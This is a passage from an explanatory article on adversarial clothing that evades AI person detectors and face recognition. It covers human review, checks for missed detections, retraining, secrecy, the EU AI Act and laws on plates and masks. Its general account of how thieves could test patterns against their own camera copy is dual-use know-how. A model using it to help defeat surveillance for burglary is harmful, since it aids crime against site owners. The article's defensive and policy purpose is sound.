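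Other sensors don't depend on what a person looks like. Radar sends out radio waves and measures how they return, so a printed or insulated pattern made for cameras is unlikely to hide someone from it. However, animals and moving branches can cause false alarms. If a trained model interprets the signal, that model may have weaknesses too. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* notes that researchers have already attacked models that interpret laser scans for self-driving cars.

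A door contact is a switch that reports when a door opens, so it has no model to fool. Suppose the contact on the warehouse's loading door works 98% of the time, and the gang has to use that door. In the example, thieves in clothes made for both sensors get past the two detectors 56% of the time. They would get past both detectors and the contact only about 1% of the time, unless they know how to disable the switch. But the contact sends its alert only when the door opens, and by then the van may already be in the yard, so the guard still needs the cameras for an early warning.

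## Human review, retraining, secrecy and the law

The guard at the warehouse looks at a picture only after a detector has found a person in it. If a thief's clothes prevent the alert, nobody looks at the recording, even though the thief may be obvious in it. The operator bought the software because nobody can watch all the video. Human review therefore protects against misses only if someone also checks footage in which the software found nothing.

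### How noticeable the patterns are

Many computed patterns are loud. Hackaday's *Wear Your Way Out Of AI Surveilance* (2026) concluded that Simon Weckert's fabric seemed to work in tests, but that people would find the wearer very hard to overlook.

Other designs are less conspicuous. Raters scored the computed camouflage by Hu and colleagues almost as high for naturalness as one of the ordinary patterns, although they were judging computer-rendered T-shirts on a web page. In *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), 114 participants ranked patches by naturalness. The paper's new patches ranked above all the earlier ones, and some participants ranked them above real images. The heated T-shirt by Long and colleagues shows no pattern until the wearer switches it on.

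These ratings come from people who were already looking at the pattern. A guard has to notice it first, and Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, found that people watching CCTV often miss unusual things. They showed footage of an alley to 84 soldiers who regularly monitor CCTV and 87 civilians who had never done so, and asked them to report aloud anything suspicious. In the footage, four people push each other around, appear to deal drugs, and steal a bicycle. Meanwhile a woman walks into the background, looks straight into the camera and leaves after nine seconds. Some participants saw her put down a parcel, and the others saw her dressed as a pirate, with a parrot on her shoulder.

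Overall, 66% of participants missed her, with 55% missing the woman with the parcel and 79% missing the pirate. The soldiers' experience did not make them less likely to miss her. Yet in a pilot test, all 20 people told to look for her saw her. Someone in a garish shirt is more like the pirate than the woman with the parcel, since guards do not look for bright clothes as a threat. A guard watching a quiet fence has less to distract them than these participants had, so the miss rate there would probably be lower, unless the gang creates a distraction, such as a fight in the street.

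People may also notice something odd and do nothing about it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Avara*, put people in a virtual self-driving car that did not stop at an altered stop sign. Between 52% and 81% took over the controls, depending on how the sign had been altered. The alteration with the lowest takeover rate was one of the two that drew the most attention in eye tracking and in a later questionnaire. The formulas researchers often use to estimate how visible an attack is predicted people's reactions poorly. The total change in pixel values had a correlation of 0.43 with taking over, but −0.11 with how long people looked at the sign. An operator shouldn't accept such a score as evidence of whether guards will see a pattern. The drivers also had a clue that guards lack, because they could feel that the car was not slowing down.

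Rare events are especially easy to miss. Näsholm and colleagues cite a simulated luggage search in which people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Intruders at most fences are much rarer than that. Attention also tends to fade over time. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews laboratory studies going back to 1948 in which people detected fewer brief targets the longer they watched. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts only four such studies in real jobs, one of which found no decline among 16 radar operators.

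Reliable software can make people worse at catching its failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more of a system's failures when it failed often, but still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* makes the similar point that a sudden failure in medical AI is hardest to catch after months of flawless work. A guard is therefore a weak safeguard against people who evade a detector that has been right all year.

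### Looking where the software found nothing

An operator can look for misses by sampling footage at random, sending in staged intruders, or saving every clip in which something moved but the detector found nobody.

The warehouse's 14 cameras record 112 hours of video in an eight-hour night. Watching a random 1% takes 67 minutes, and a thief who is in view for one minute has about a 1% chance of being in the sample. Random sampling is therefore nearly useless for catching a rare intruder. In a busy place, it can measure how often the detector misses ordinary people. If a reviewer marks 300 people in random frames from a station and the detector missed 15 of them, the miss rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2.5% to 7.5%. But if one passerby in 10,000 is trying to evade the system, the sample has a 3% chance of including an evader.

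Staged intruders solve that problem because the operator knows when they crossed the fence. Ten crossings a month, at about ten minutes each, take less than two hours of staff time. If all ten raise an alert, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, but after a year with no misses in 120 crossings, the upper limit drops to 2.5%. That figure applies only to the disguises the staff used, so staff should change disguises often. Staged crossings also give the guard some real people to find among the false alerts. With ten false alerts a night, ten crossings a month raise the share of genuine alerts from almost zero to about 3%. The luggage results suggest that this should help, but they don't show how much.

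The third check compares each frame with the one before and saves a clip if a large area changes while the detector reports no person. The comparison doesn't use a learned model of what a person looks like, so a printed pattern can't fool it, and a bright shirt may even make the change larger. It would also have caught the Marines' moving cardboard box. The reviewing time depends on the weather. If branches, foxes and headlights produce 200 ten-second clips a night, someone needs 33 minutes to watch them.

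| Check at the warehouse | Staff time | Best at finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% of footage | 67 minutes a night | Common faults, such as a dirty lens | Almost never includes a real intruder |
| Ten staged intruders | Under 2 hours a month | Misses of known disguises | Says nothing about disguises nobody tried |
| Motion without a detection | 33 minutes a night | Unknown disguises that move | Very slow movement, clothes that match the background |

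The motion check makes the best use of time at a quiet site. Something is always moving in a station hall, so random sampling and staged intruders work better there.

The way the software presents its results also affects what reviewers miss. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) tested computer marks that highlight likely cancers on mammograms. People missed fewer cancers if they searched the image before seeing the marks, without raising more false alarms. When the marks were optional, few people used them. By the same logic, a reviewer at the warehouse should watch each clip without the detector's boxes, write down what they see, and then switch the boxes on.

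### The retraining race

Once a check finds a pattern that fools the detector, the supplier can add pictures of it to the training data. Computing time is a small part of the cost. Training PBCAT would cost about $700 at $2 an hour for each graphics card. Testing takes longer, because a detector that improves on one kind of picture can get worse on others. The new version then has to reach every camera.

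How the two sides compare depends on who the evader is:

| | Supplier and operator | Seller of patterned clothes | Gang that computes its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns that the other side has changed | When a check finds a miss | When a customer reports a failure | By testing on its own camera |
| Makes a new version | Days of computing, weeks of testing | Days of computing, weeks of production | Days of computing, then printing |
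| Puts it into use | New software on every camera | A new garment for every customer | A few sets of clothes |

Retraining most affects people who buy a shirt, because the shirt stays the same while the software changes. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, warns that even a tested garment may stop working with the next version. Its owner would not be told about the update. Retraining hinders a gang with its own copy of the camera much less, because the gang can test its clothes the day before a burglary.

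Makers of patterns know that publishing a design helps surveillance suppliers counter it, so noRecognition keeps its strongest ones offline, Fast Company Middle East reports. Each buyer gets a different pattern, so a supplier who photographs one shirt learns about only that one. Suppliers can still train their systems on patterns they compute themselves. Such training helped the filter SAC against an unfamiliar type of patch, but it never fully protected YOLOv10 from the next round of patches computed against it.

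One Hackaday reader expected operators to tune their systems to look for a shirt's pattern and so detect its wearer. Another replied that this would cause false alarms, because the pattern resembles something else to the model. False alarms are a risk if the supplier trains only on pictures of people in the shirt, since the detector may then learn that the pattern itself means "person" and detect one in a curtain with the same print. Adding pictures of the fabric with nobody in it should reduce that risk.

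Installed cameras are the slowest part of the operator's defence to update. The two thermal cameras share a detector on a server, so one installation updates both. Each of the twelve colour cameras needs its own update, and an evader who finds that two of them still run last year's version will climb over the fence there. An old camera may also lack the computing power for a larger model. A purchase contract should therefore state for how many years the supplier will update the model, and how quickly it will issue an update after someone reports a pattern that evades detection.

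### What secrecy buys

An operator can keep the model, its version, the threshold and the built-in defences secret. This makes evasion somewhat harder, because patterns usually work less well on a detector they weren't designed for, and an evader who doesn't know the threshold can't tell how much a pattern has to lower the score.

But secrecy also keeps out the people who would report a weakness. Suppose that if a supplier published the details of its system, a gang would find a weakness after two months and outside researchers would help the supplier fix it after three. A site using the system would be exposed for one month. If the supplier kept the details secret, the gang might need eight months to find the weakness, but the supplier, working alone, would need twelve to fix it. The gang would find it six months later but have four months to exploit it. The delay helps only if the supplier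 uses the extra time to test the system.

Hiding the threshold and the position of the thermal cameras does little harm, because outsiders don't need either to test the model, and the operator can change both if they leak. Hiding the test results does much more harm, because buyers can't compare products without them. A reasonable policy is to give independent testers full access under a confidentiality agreement, publish their methods and success rates, and withhold the weights and the site's settings. The policy also needs to include an address where strangers can report a working disguise without fear of a lawsuit.

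### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lifecycle. It explicitly requires their makers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate and leaves most of the technical detail to European standards.

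These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Annex III includes remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a station against a watchlist. It doesn't list software that only detects that a person is present, so the warehouse's detectors are probably not high-risk, and its operator would have to write any robustness requirement into the contract. Article 13 helps buyers of high-risk systems by requiring the maker to state, in the instructions for use, the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity at which it tested the system, along with known circumstances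 that could reduce them. An operator who buys face recognition can ask whether those tests included disguises and adaptive attacks.

The Act also requires human oversight and mentions people's tendency to rely too much on automatic output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities where the requirement is considered disproportionate. This rule protects people from wrong matches but doesn't address misses, because a miss produces no match to review.

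Since February 2025, a separate rule in Article 5 has banned law enforcement from using real-time biometric identification in public spaces, with some exceptions. Long and colleagues' summary of the ban omits the limit to law enforcement. Police may still use live identification to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. They need national legislation that allows it and approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can request that approval up to 24 hours after starting.

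### Licence plates and covered faces

The AI Act regulates those who make and use surveillance systems. The laws that apply to people who evade them are mostly older, and only a few, mainly those on licence plates, were written with computer-generated patterns in mind. Schappert (2026), in *Fighting Flock*, reports that drivers are trying methods ranging from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns against Flock's cameras, and a barrier over the plate is illegal in many US states.

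Florida tightened its law on obscuring licence plates in October 2025. Section 320.061 prohibits putting any material on or around a plate that makes it harder to read, detect or record. Knowingly doing so is a second-degree misdemeanour, punishable by up to 60 days in jail and a $500 fine. The same reform made it a crime to buy or own a device for obscuring plates, a more serious crime to make or sell one, and a felony to use one while committing or fleeing a crime. California's Vehicle Code prohibits selling or driving with products that obscure a plate from people or from electronic readers used by the police.

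Florida's law covers recording a plate as well as reading it, so a faint pattern that only a camera misreads can break the law even if police officers can read the plate. It is less clear whether the law covers a patterned car body, such as the wrapped Toyota from the Flock test, which was meant to stop the camera from recognising a car at all. A prosecutor could argue that the wrap surrounds the plate and prevents its recording, and the driver could answer that the law is about the plate, which was in plain view.

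Laws on face coverings vary more:

- France has banned covering the face in public since its law of 2010, with exceptions that include health and work. Since 2019, hiding the face without good reason at a demonstration with actual or likely disorder can bring a year in prison and a €15,000 fine.
- Germany's federal assembly law bans any get-up at outdoor demonstrations that can prevent identification and is meant to do so. That wording could include face paint.
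- In England and Wales, police can order people to remove items that hide their identity, but only in an area and period that a senior officer has authorised.
- Nassau County in New York State banned most masks worn to hide identity in public in 2024, with exceptions for health and religion.

A patterned shirt leaves the face uncovered, so these laws would rarely apply to it. But Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, expects that such clothes could be banned if they proved effective, according to The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*.

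### Whose evasion should an operator resist?

Those who want surveillance to withstand evasion point to the people it is meant to stop. London's police credit face recognition with hundreds of arrests a year, and victims suffer when a suspect can escape it by wearing a pair of goggles. In France, the police, the transport companies SNCF and RATP, and the city of Cannes praised the software they tried around the 2024 Paris Olympics, according to the French Sénat. The official evaluation committee found that the experiment's design did not infringe civil liberties.

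Rachele Didero, founder of Cap_able, which makes some of the clothes, argues in The Week that people can refuse cookies on a website but cannot opt out of cameras in the street. Ynetnews' *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* cites a British poll in which about 60% saw facial recognition as another step towards a surveillance society. Some wearers also intend the garment as a protest, which can succeed even if the camera detects them. Schneier fears that others will rely on it for real protection. Those people have the most to lose if it fails, and even Daniel Preuß of the label Urban Privacy says that no garment can guarantee immunity.

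An operator can't tell from the technique why someone is evading a camera. Long and colleagues present their heated T-shirt as privacy protection, and several of them work at a Chinese military research institute. The operator can judge only the camera's location, its purpose and its effect on everyone else who passes it.

Nobody has a right to be inside the warehouse fence unseen at three in the morning, so the operator can justify retraining, thermal cameras and the motion check, provided the cameras don't also film the public pavement.

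Nearly everyone in a square or a station is there lawfully, including nearly everyone in a patterned shirt. The operator therefore has good reason to distinguish between defences that treat the wearer like anyone else, such as a better-trained detector or a second camera angle, and defences that single the wearer out, such as an alert for patterned clothing. If the system counts people to prevent a crush, a better detector or extra camera also protects the wearer, who is in as much danger as the rest of the crowd. With clothing alerts, if 50 people at a march wear such patterns and one of them is wanted, staff who follow up every alert will bother 49 people because of what they are wearing.

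How much a defence may intrude also depends on what the surveillance achieves. Dumortier (2026), a legal adviser to France's national human rights commission, notes that members of parliament and the evaluation committee found that AI video had not contributed significantly to security at the Games. The Sénat considered the results too limited to justify either keeping the software or abandoning it, and saw reasons to extend the trial. An operator with such limited results has a weak case for storing more footage of the public just to find people the software missed. It can instead test whether the software misses people by staging intrusions with people who have agreed to take part.
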